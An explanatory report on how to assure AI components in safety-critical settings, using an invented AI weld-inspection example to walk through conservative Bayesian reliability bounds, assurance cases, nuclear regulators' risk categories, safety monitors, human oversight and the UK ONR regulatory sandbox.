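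Suppose a component is either good, missing 1 crack in 2,000, or bad, missing 1 in 500. A good one has about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests, and a bad one about 0.25 per cent. If a component passes, an assessor who had thought good and bad equally likely should put the chance that it is bad at about 1 per cent. An assessor who read the same report but had thought that 95 per cent of such components were bad should put it at about 17 per cent.

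Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings". The second is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a degree of belief held before the test, called a prior, and updates it as results arrive. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible miss rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail. Many choose a curve for the prior because it is mathematically convenient. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that curve, so an arbitrary choice can make an unsafe system look safe.

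In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 50 per cent confident that the component misses no more than 1 crack in 10,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the confidence before the test that the miss rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor needs to rule out. For a test of n demands without a miss, the least favourable prior puts the belief θ exactly at ε, and all the rest just above p, where a bad component is most likely to pass. The confidence after the test is then at least

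θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the weld component, with a goal of 1 miss in 10,000 and a target of 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Tests without a miss for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The classical figure of 2,995 is too low for the assessors in the first two rows and too high for the one in the third. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ, cautiously, on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Conventional safety software sometimes has such a record, but a new kind of AI component usually doesn't, so its assessor should start nearer the top of the table. Earlier versions of the method covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with some failures, because AI systems do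 fail in operation.

### How tests shrink the bound

The same approach improves the bound on the next demand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, concede that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. They show that it falls quickly once tests begin. With the weld component's figures, a claim of 1 miss in 1,000 and an initial doubt of 5 per cent, their formula gives these results:

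| Cracked welds tested without a miss | Bound on misses per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 |

A component that misses every crack cannot pass even one test. After 100 tests, the worst case is a component that misses about 1 crack in 90, which is enough to matter but still leaves it a reasonable chance of having passed.

The bound never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the component passes, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that it can go lower if the assessor believes the software might contain no faults. In one of their examples, the assessor starts out 95 per cent confident in a claim of 1 failure in 2,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is 0.00052. If half of the assessor's belief is that the software is perfect, the bound is 0.00019. That belief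 is reasonable for a very simple program that engineers have formally verified, such as a monitor that sends any image with a row of dead pixels to an inspector, but hardly anyone would hold it about a neural network that looks for cracks.

These results require test images that match those in service and a reliable way to recognise every miss. A test cannot reduce doubt about its own validity. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the component is bad and the test could not have shown it, because somebody removed the difficult images. Otherwise, the component misses exactly 1 crack in 1,000. In the first case it is sure to pass 2,995 tests, but in the second it passes only 5 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability of the first case has therefore risen from 1 per cent to

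0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

A long perfect record can therefore be a reason to check the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a similar effect when the assessor suspects that each test tends to repeat the result of the one before. In its example, as successful tests accumulate, confidence that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 first rises and then falls.

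If the component misses a crack during the test, correcting it and restarting the count from zero can be less cautious than it seems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation, and to assume that the correction made no difference. Even this may be optimistic for a retrained network, since retraining can make a component worse.

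### The argument for deployment

Manufacturers usually compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. For the weld component, the argument might run:

1. In tests, the component misses fewer cracks than the inspectors do.
2. It will miss cracks at the same rate in the plant.
3. The cracks it misses are no more dangerous than those the inspectors miss.
4. The plant should therefore use the component.

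The first premise is a measurement that others can check by repeating the test, giving the inspectors and the component the same images. The assurance risk lies mainly in the second and third premises, which go beyond what anyone has measured.

The second premise fails if the plant differs from the test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines this problem for a self-driving car that operates in one city through different seasons. Counting the summer miles in full could lead to overconfident claims about winter, but discarding them would waste information and require costly new tests. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from before and after the change, which reduces the new testing needed. At the plant, records from the old X-ray machines could support a claim about a new one in this way, if the assessor can justify a belief about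 how similar the machines are.

Good test results do little to support the third premise. If the component catches all 2,995 cracks, there are no misses to examine, so nobody knows whether the cracks it eventually misses will be shallow or deep. The pattern of misses matters too. An inspector's lapses are scattered over the year, whereas a component that cannot detect one type of crack may pass every pipe in a bad batch, and all of them may go into the same pipeline.

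People may also judge the same harm differently when a machine causes it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one in an accident caused by a human driver. On that view, autonomous vehicles would have to cause far fewer deaths than human drivers do now to be acceptable.

### How much doubt cancels the advantage?

Suppose inspectors who are given enough time miss 1 crack in 100, half the rate of the hurried inspectors in the earlier example. The manufacturer claims that the component misses 1 in 1,000. If the claim is false, it misses 1 in 5. The component and the inspectors are equally good when

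(1 − x) × 0.001 + x × 0.2 = 0.01.

Solving for x gives 0.009 / 0.199 ≈ 0.045. If the doubt exceeds about 4.5 per cent, the component is expected to miss more cracked pipes than the inspectors, although its claimed miss rate is a tenth of theirs. At 5 per cent doubt, the plant should expect the component to miss about 11 cracked pipes a year, compared with 10 for the inspectors.

The break-even point depends strongly on how bad the component would be if the claim were false.

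| Miss rate if the claim is false | Doubt at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 4.5% |
| Every crack | 0.9% |

Improving the claimed rate matters much less. If the developers could claim 1 miss in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the break-even doubt in the third row would rise only from 4.5 to 5.0 per cent. The manufacturer would gain more by looking for evidence that the claim is true, or by adding a monitor that limits the damage if it is false.

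The third premise determines how much each miss counts in the calculation. If the cracks the component misses are twice as likely to burst a pipe, the break-even doubt falls to 2 per cent. If they are ten times as likely, the component has no advantage even when nobody doubts the claim.

An average also does not show how differently the two options can turn out. The inspectors will let through about 10 cracked pipes a year. At the break-even point, the component will probably let through 1, but there is a 4.5 per cent chance that it will let through 200. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend asking how much harm could occur before anyone notices a bad decision, and whether recovery is possible.

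The plant could test the component by having inspectors also examine every image for the first week. That is about 4,000 images, of which about 20 show a cracked weld. A component that misses 1 crack in 5 would catch all 20 only 1.2 per cent of the time, so if the component does catch them all, a doubt of 5 per cent falls to about 0.06 per cent. That could settle the decision, unless the component's weakness depends on something that didn't occur that week, such as a worn detector or a different grade of steel.

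### Made-up numbers, pessimism and the cost of refusal

Critics object that a doubt of 5 per cent is only an opinion, and that calculating with it makes it look more precise than it is. A review described in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) supports this concern. It found that each of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case could give implausible results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about its seals at low temperatures, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

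Leaving out numbers is also risky. In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. A plant manager who approves the weld component is acting as if the doubt were below 4.5 per cent, even if nobody has stated a figure. The break-even calculation makes this assumption explicit, and experts need only judge whether the doubt is above or below 4.5 per cent. If they place it between 10 and 30 per cent, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The doubt may well be that large with current methods, since Bloomfield and Rushby say that random tests, attempts to provoke failures and robustness checks deliver "very low confidence" in AI components.

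Bishop and colleagues accept that the complaint that the bound is too pessimistic is partly right. But *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* argues that such methods can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. An assessor who finds the result absurd can add something they know, such as a limit on how badly the component could fail, but must then defend that addition.

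Sizewell B, the nuclear power station with two separate protection systems, shows that a modest claim can be useful. Bishop and colleagues recount that its computerised system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a stronger claim was possible for the hard-wired system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive statistical tests later supported it with high confidence. With a monitor or a pressure test, a weaker claim could also be sufficient for the weld component.

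Rejecting a better system can also do harm. Suppose the doubt about the claim for the weld component is 2 per cent, and the component would miss 1 crack in 5 if the claim were false. The plant should then expect to ship about 5 cracked pipes a year, half as many as with the inspectors. But the worst-case bound, which assumes that the component misses every crack if the claim is false, is 21. A manager who compares this with the inspectors' 10 will keep the inspectors, and the plant should then expect to ship about 5 more cracked pipes a year than it would with the component. This compares a worst case for the component with a realistic estimate for the inspectors. The bound is suitable when the plant needs a figure that it can be sure is not too low, but choosing between the component and the inspectors requires realistic estimates of both.

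### Recording doubts or calculating them

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, puts logic before numbers. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. The conditions that make a step deductive become claims that need their own evidence. For the weld component, one such claim would be that the test images resemble the plant's.

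The people building the case also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or step might be wrong, such as "Someone removed the blurred images." They must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt if they judge the risk negligible. They record all of this so that a reviewer with the same worry can see how they answered it. The case is finished when no credible new information would change the decision.

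Assurance 2.0 also asks whether the evidence could distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, a, with its probability if the claim is false, b:

(a − b) / (a + b).

If the component would pass a test on sharp images 90 per cent of the time whether or not it misses blurred cracks, the result is zero, and the test provides no evidence about blurred cracks. If a test on the plant's own images would pass 90 per cent of good components and 10 per cent of bad ones, the result is 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to exact values here, because the benefit comes from asking the question.

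Bloomfield and Rushby assess numerical confidence last, and they used to recommend doing so by adding up the doubts in all the supporting claims or multiplying the confidences. With 20 claims at 99 per cent each, adding the doubts leaves only 80 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Reaching 95 per cent would require 99.75 per cent for every claim, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that even 95 per cent may easily be too little where the risks are high. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the structure of the argument.

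Their new method combines claims differently depending on the reason for combining them. If two independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, it multiplies the doubts. Suppose the developers' test leaves a doubt of 5 per cent about the weld component, and a second team's test, taken alone, leaves 10 per cent. Together they leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, which is far below the break-even point of 4.5 per cent.

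As with the auditors' formula, that figure depends on the two tests failing for unrelated reasons. For safeguards not shown to be independent, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends the more cautious rule that the chance of both failing can be as high as the smaller of the two individual probabilities. For the two tests, this rule gives a doubt of up to 5 per cent, which is above the break-even point. Whether the plant should use the component may therefore depend on whether the second team collected its own images.

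In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) propose an assurance measure, the calculated probability that a system has a stated property. They criticise earlier attempts to score assurance cases for assessing the structure of the argument instead of the system, and for relying on subjective data that others cannot easily validate. A computer can update their measure during operation, so a drop in confidence can also trigger a response from the system.

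They demonstrate the idea on an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network with more than two million parameters uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The measure of assurance is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline at a given moment.

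The true position is unknown during operation, so a second statistical model estimates it from the camera image, the network's recent outputs and the aircraft's earlier positions. This model also uses the output of a detector for unusual images, because the network was sensitive to them. Asaadi and colleagues built the model from simulated taxi runs in different weather and at different times of day, with the true position supplied by the simulator. They can also run the model a few steps ahead to forecast whether the aircraft will stay within the limit.

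A high value is trustworthy only if this second model is right. The model divides the possible positions into nine ranges, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. Even if it assigned equal probability to all nine, and so gave no information about where the aircraft was, the measure would still be 7/9, or 78 per cent, which anyone setting a threshold for stopping the aircraft needs to know. The measure also leaves out any unmodelled difference between the simulator and a real runway.

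In Assurance 2.0, "the simulator may not match the runway" would be a defeater that somebody would have to answer before the aircraft was approved. Asaadi and colleagues' measure might also show that the camera has just become dirty, which a written answer cannot do. If a manufacturer uses both methods, the assurance case has to include the model behind the measure, along with the evidence for that model and any doubts about it.

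## How regulators and standards set the assurance required

The break-even calculation for the weld component requires the doubt about the claim and the miss rate if the claim is false, and regulators rarely have these figures. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (the CNSC, ONR and NRC) say there is currently no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component in a system will fail. Regulators and their advisers therefore sort uses of AI into a few broad categories and expect stronger evidence for the riskier ones.

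### Consequence and autonomy

The CNSC, ONR and NRC place each use of AI in one of four regions defined by two axes. Their paper sets no requirements, but it shows how the three regulators approach the problem.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one: more flexibility in deployment | Region two: less time for people to respond to faults |
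| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three: people can check the output before acting on it | Region four: people may be unable to check the output in time |

If the plant's pipes carry reactor coolant, a missed crack could release radioactive material, so the weld component belongs in the bottom row. It falls in region four because the pipe ships without further inspection once the component passes a weld. If an inspector read every image before the pipe shipped, the same component with the same weights would move to region three, because the scheme grades how AI is used rather than the AI itself.

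The vertical axis represents one half of output risk, the harm that follows an error. More autonomy increases both risks, because people have fewer chances to catch an error before it does harm and assessors have more possible behaviour to understand. Neither axis reflects how often the component is wrong or how good the evidence about it is, so a component that misses 1 crack in 1,000 and one that misses 1 in 5 fall in the same region.

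A use in the top row can still cause harm indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can force the reactor to shut down too, so the reactor's safety systems have to work more often than their designers intended. Someone who looked only at the turbine would have classed the AI as harmless.

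### Failures that nobody notices

Adelard's route map for ONR extends this scheme with two tables. The first grades risk by autonomy alone, as low for AI that gives information or advice, medium for AI with limited control, and high for fully autonomous AI. These ratings are relative, and Adelard warns that even an advisory system could pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about critical operations.

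The second table compares the effect of a failure on safety with how easily anyone would notice the failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitors would easily catch it or if it would be obvious to a person overseeing the system. It is undetectable if finding it would take in-depth human analysis or if the output is wrong but plausible, and it may then continue until it starts to harm other parts of the plant.

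The weld component can fail in both ways. If a row of the X-ray detector stops working, a simple program can find the black line in the images and raise the alarm. If the component misses a crack, it gives the weld a low score, as it would a sound weld, and the plant may learn of the crack only when the pipe leaks. For pipes that carry reactor coolant, the first failure is rated medium and the second high.

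Detectability also affects both risks. An unnoticed error can do harm for longer, and it leaves the manufacturer's false belief uncorrected because the records show no failures.

The table below compares two ways of using the component on such pipes.

| Scheme | Component passes welds by itself | Inspector also reads every image |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence and autonomy | Region four | Region three |
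| Autonomy alone | Medium (limited control) | Low (advice) |
| Effect and detectability of a missed crack | High | Medium if the inspector would notice the crack, otherwise high |

The route map leaves out the frequency of failure because it may be hard to determine for AI. For example, Adelard says the likelihood of failure on inputs unlike the training data is very difficult to estimate and may change when developers retrain the component. Omitting the frequency prevents a developer from earning a lower rating with an unjustified number, but a developer who reduces the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 also gets no credit in the table. The rating can help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but it cannot show whether the component is good enough.

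Adelard does not want to grade how difficult assurance is in fixed levels, because the difficulty depends on the kind of AI and will change as methods improve. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on functional safety and AI, does use classes of technology, combined with levels of usage. Adelard considers AI standards in general too immature to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems.

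In the meantime, it recommends introducing AI in stages. Operators would begin with uses that hardly affect safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. They would then move to uses that conventional monitors can keep within safe limits, then to uses that are hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable, and finally to safety-critical uses. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components for functions with low integrity requirements within about one to five years. It expects AI in control rooms to become justifiable in three to ten years.

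### Letting a monitor carry the safety claim

Adelard expects a safety case to be mainly about the system around the AI components, because it has doubts about the components themselves. The case can include claims that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other components or people prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it adds. A real case will usually combine these claims to cover different hazards.

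The simplest design makes every output safe. An AI component might adjust the flow of cooling water to save energy, while conventional software rejects any setting below 40 litres a second. If engineers can show that every setting of 40 or more is safe, the safety claim needs no assumption about the AI, and reviewers only have to check the code that compares each setting with 40. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe behind such a limit. The operator must therefore also show that the AI does the job better than the conventional alternatives.

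Often some of the AI's possible outputs are dangerous, and a monitor has to recognise and block them. Suppose the monitor fails to block 1 dangerous command in 1,000. If the AI issues 100 such commands a day, one gets through every 10 days on average, but if it issues one a month, one gets through about every 83 years. A monitor greatly reduces what people have to prove about the AI, but unless it is perfect, they still need an upper limit on how often the AI issues dangerous commands.

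A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger when it detects a problem. A robot can stop where it is, but a system that keeps a process running may have no safe way to stop. Since conventional software can rarely take over the AI's job, Adelard expects control to pass to a person in most cases.

### What monitors can and cannot recognise

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor by what they examine.

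- Environment monitors check that the inputs are within the operating conditions. A program that detects dead pixels or blurred X-ray images is one.
- Health monitors check the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. They usually depend on the AI component or its outputs, so they are subject to many of the same doubts.
- Behaviour monitors check the outputs against limits known to be safe, such as the minimum flow of cooling water.

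Environment monitors work well when the operating conditions are a range of temperatures or pressures, but less well for a condition like "images in adequate light", which is hard to define precisely enough for a program. Researchers are developing detectors for inputs unlike the training data, but these detectors rely on the same data, and Adelard advises against depending on them heavily. It may be easier to change the environment, for example by installing extra lamps and a light meter in a plant, than to prove that a program recognises every image that is too dark.

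Behaviour monitors work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, an AI component might propose 1,000 designs for a pipe support, 990 of which would break. If conventional software can reliably calculate the strength of each design, the engineers can discard the 990 and use the best of the rest. Adelard accepts that using an AI with a very high failure rate may be justifiable for such work.

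The weld component is at the opposite extreme. It outputs a single score, and 0.1 is a normal score, so no limit on the score can reveal that this particular weld has a crack. A monitor could catch the error only by examining the weld in another way, such as with a pressure test, or by reading the image as accurately as the component does, which conventional software probably can't do.

Tighter limits make monitoring easier but may remove the reason for using AI. A robot that may move only within one metre of its starting point is easy to keep safe, but it cannot clear a room. Monitors can also intervene too readily. If one stops the production line 20 times a day for no reason, staff will be tempted to switch it off.

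### The case for near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for minimizing trust in AI. They hold that people must have a near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how to be sure this was done correctly. They consider such an understanding infeasible for AI and machine learning.

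Their argument begins with a puzzle about aircraft.

1. A catastrophic failure should not occur in the whole life of all the aircraft of one type. These make about 100 million to 1 billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ an hour.
2. Tests alone cannot show this. Even for the even odds described earlier, they would have to last about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years.
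3. Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions. The difference is that the engineers can give good reasons for believing that the critical parts contain no dangerous faults.
4. If the engineers are, for example, 95 per cent confident of this before testing begins, a test of n hours without failure makes about another 10n hours without failure likely.
5. A new type may fly only about 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. Experience from each year then supports the next year's larger fleet.
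6. A trained network works for reasons that nobody can state and check. Its developers may therefore be unable to justify the confidence in step 4, and without it they are back at step 2.

The argument is a good explanation of why testing is enough for aircraft software but would not be enough for a neural network with the same target. It is weaker when the target is modest. Supporting a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for the weld component takes 2,995 representative cracked welds, which is slow and expensive but possible, even if nobody understands the network. Near-complete understanding matters most when the required reliability is far too high to demonstrate by testing.

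Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding the AI with simpler systems, the most critical of which engineers can build and assure conventionally. They acknowledge that a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to locate those vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. A guard that relies on machine learning may fail to detect the same vehicle that the AI missed.

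They therefore allow a hierarchy, in which a guard that uses some AI has a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to conventional systems. The contrasting approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, relies on evidence about the AI components themselves. They accept that both approaches are needed. The more a guard depends on AI to perceive the world, the more of the original assurance problem remains.

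### When the monitor is a person

Reactor operators trust their instruments for good reasons. According to the CNSC, ONR and NRC, operators can memorise the logic circuits, recognise when a circuit isn't working as expected, and compare one instrument with another. They can't do anything similar with many AI systems. They may then second-guess every output, or trust outputs too readily (automation bias) and no longer be an effective backup.

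Putting a person in the loop does not ensure that they know when to intervene. Adelard distinguishes suspecting that something may be wrong from realising that there is an error. The operator must first become suspicious, and then needs time and some way to investigate. Once the error is confirmed, somebody has to find the cause, stop the error from doing more harm, and prevent it from recurring.

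At the weld plant, a supervisor who sees only the scores has no reason to question a score of 0.1 for a cracked weld. To find the crack, the supervisor would have to read the image, which is the work the manufacturer bought the component to avoid. Adelard adds that operators should in some sense be able to do the task themselves, but people lose skills they rarely use.

False alarms also weaken human checks, because inspectors who get used to them may clear real cracks. The component flags about 4,000 images a year, of which about 1,000 show cracks. If the inspectors wrongly clear 2 per cent of those cracked welds, about 20 cracked pipes ship because of the inspectors and only 1 because of the component. The claim about the component is still true, but the plant ships 21 cracked pipes in all. Lowering the threshold until the component flags 20,000 images might prevent its one miss, but it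 would give the inspectors five times as much work, with a crack in only 1 image in 20.

Adelard describes three arrangements for human oversight. In the strictest, the AI does only specified tasks, and only on request. In the second, a person mediates all its decisions or just the key ones. In the loosest, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers the second the most realistic for nuclear uses. However, AI is often chosen because a system has to decide quickly or process large volumes of data, and Adelard notes that the second arrangement may not suit such systems.

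### The case for faster adoption

Caution also has drawbacks. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) are from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations that work with it. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that the department must deploy AI faster than it has in the past to remain competitive. They attribute slow adoption to uncertainty about development, testing, assurance and acquisition, including what the requirements are.

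The framework aims to save time without accepting weaker evidence. It sets out steps, criteria for completing them and points at which someone must give approval, so a development team knows from the start what it will have to show. Teams can reuse evidence from existing safety, security and ethics reviews in a single assurance case, instead of repeating tests for each reviewer.

A single case may also reveal dangers that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two reviews. A security team tests its software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by placing a printed pattern in front of its camera.

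The framework can shorten delays caused by confusion, but not delays caused by missing evidence. Clear instructions would help the weld manufacturer organise its case, but the plant would still need three years to produce 2,995 cracked welds. Kapusta and colleagues also leave templates, guides and worked examples to future work, so the gain in speed is still a prediction.

Their position conflicts with Bloomfield and Rushby's only in some cases. Under either position, an office tool that sorts spare-part orders could go into use quickly, because its failures do little harm. The two positions would conflict over a system that is urgently needed, could do serious harm and has no reliable guard.

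### Comparing the risks with the benefits

Adelard asks what a particular use of AI would gain, because different gains justify different amounts of risk.

The largest gains may come from tasks that neither people nor conventional software can do, such as finding signs of future failures in very large sets of plant data. AI systems for these tasks are also the hardest to validate, because nobody can easily recognise a wrong answer. If the AI fails, no person or conventional software can take over.

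In other cases, AI may do an existing task better than a conventional system. If the conventional system is already adequate, it may be hard to argue that replacing it reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Adelard thinks AI is unlikely to be better on every input. A small improvement on some inputs would be a poor reason to introduce new kinds of failure that nobody can list completely.

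AI can also reduce harm by replacing a person in a dangerous place. A robot that sorts radioactive waste spares workers a dose of radiation, even if it sorts no better than they do. The comparison has to include recovery from failures. If the robot jams twice a year and freeing it exposes workers to more radiation than a year of sorting would have, the robot has increased their exposure.

The assurance required also depends on the scale of use. Replacing one large vehicle with ten small autonomous ones reduces the harm from a single crash. But if all ten run the same model, one mistake in the training data could make them all crash in the same conditions. Training each on slightly different data might provide some variety, but the effect is unpredictable, and each version would need separate testing.

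Using AI as a second reader is a more modest option. Inspectors with enough time would read every weld image and miss 10 of the 1,000 cracks a year, and the component would alert them when its result differed from theirs. If it flagged 9 of the 10 missed cracks and the inspectors always accepted its warnings, 1 cracked pipe would ship. If they wrongly dismissed half of those warnings, 5.5 would ship on average, still fewer than 10. Adelard expects the person to keep the final decision here. The plant would save no inspection time, and it would lose the benefit if inspectors read less carefully because they expected the component to catch their mistakes.

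### What the UK sandbox found

A regulatory sandbox lets companies discuss a new technology with regulators before they apply for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes one that ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved nuclear operators, other regulators and AI experts. The participants worked through proposed AI uses in workshops. They wrote mock assurance cases around three claims: that the requirements were sufficiently defined, that the system initially met them, and that it would continue to meet them.

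One proposal closely resembles the invented weld example. One AI component would sort X-ray images of welds by whether they showed defects, and a second would decide whether each defect was acceptable or needed action. A radiographer would review every image flagged for action but check the cleared ones only periodically. ONR reports a rough estimate that this could save £20 million on a typical new nuclear power station.

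The target was to detect 90 per cent of the defects that need action, with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. By the earlier formula, detecting all 29 such defects in a test would meet this target, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, which is below 0.05. Both AI components have to be right about a defect, so if their errors were independent, each would need a success rate of about 95 per cent for the two together to reach 90 per cent.

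If a system only just met this target, the invented plant would ship about 100 cracked pipes a year. Such a target makes sense only if other safeguards deal with the defects that get through, and the proposal relied on several independent layers of protection. Periodic checks of the cleared images would contribute little by themselves, because an inspector who re-read 1 per cent of them would find about one of the 100 missed cracks a year.

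The proposal also shows how hard it is to get suitable data. Good manufacturing produces few defects, so developers may have to borrow images of defects from elsewhere or generate artificial ones. The developers had trained and tested their models only on images with defects, so their tests could measure how many defects a model misses but not, directly, how often it would flag a weld with no defects. ONR notes that the requirements must include the balance between false alarms and misses.

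A second group of proposals concerned nuclear waste. In one, an AI component would pick out particular items for sorting, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The AI detected about 80 per cent of the items, whereas the existing manual process, which also included gamma checks, had sent no items to the wrong place. The detector is a good monitor because it measures radiation directly instead of judging the same picture again. It can catch items that the AI wrongly picks out, but not necessarily those that the AI overlooks and never sends to it.

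ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing UK regulation, which sets goals and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. This finding does not establish that the systems are safe. The participants had limited information, the report isn't a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application. ONR notes that in some proposals the AI did not play a significant role in the overall operation, so later steps would partly make up for its failures. The sandbox therefore offers little evidence about systems where nothing else would catch the AI's failures.

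ONR recommends that operators begin with stricter controls where the AI's reliability is very uncertain, and relax them as they gain experience. For the weld component, inspectors might read every image at first and then gradually fewer. This lets operators learn while they can still recover from mistakes, provided someone decides in advance what evidence would justify each reduction.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

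Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the assurance case. On this definition, stakeholders have to consider the remaining uncertainty and agree to go ahead, so passing a test is not enough.

In the UK nuclear industry, that responsibility rests with the dutyholder, the organisation with legal duties for the site. ONR says a dutyholder may wish to pass some governance work to its suppliers but remains legally accountable. It therefore needs enough expertise of its own to judge what it is buying. This can be difficult if a supplier treats its training data or model as a trade secret, and the dutyholder can then approve a system without seeing the evidence it needs to understand the risk.

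The CNSC, ONR and NRC say that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept a similar one. The same caution applies when a company moves a model from one use to another. For example, the regulators say that if an AI model for inspecting one type of metal weld were transferred to another type, its usefulness would depend heavily on the data behind it.

The people who decide have to know about both kinds of risk. Kapusta and colleagues ask whether "the known residual risks and the risks related to the understanding of risks" are acceptable, which corresponds closely to output risk and assurance risk. The manager of the weld plant would need to know at least:

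- what the claim covers, including the grades of steel, the X-ray machines and the version of the component;
- how many cracked pipes the plant should expect to ship if the claim is true, how many if it is false, and how strongly the assessors doubt it;
- which failures a monitor or inspector would catch, and which would go unnoticed until a pipe leaked;
- how many cracked pipes would ship without the component;
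- which changes would end the approval, and who can stop the component.

If the assessors cannot give a number for the doubt, they should say so and describe its main sources. A manager learns more from "We have not tested the component on blurred images" than from a rating of "medium".

Kapusta and colleagues also want to inform the people who use an AI system or are subject to its decisions. At the weld plant, this includes the inspectors, who need to know which kinds of crack the component tends to miss, and the company that buys the pipes, which must decide how often to inspect its pipeline for leaks.
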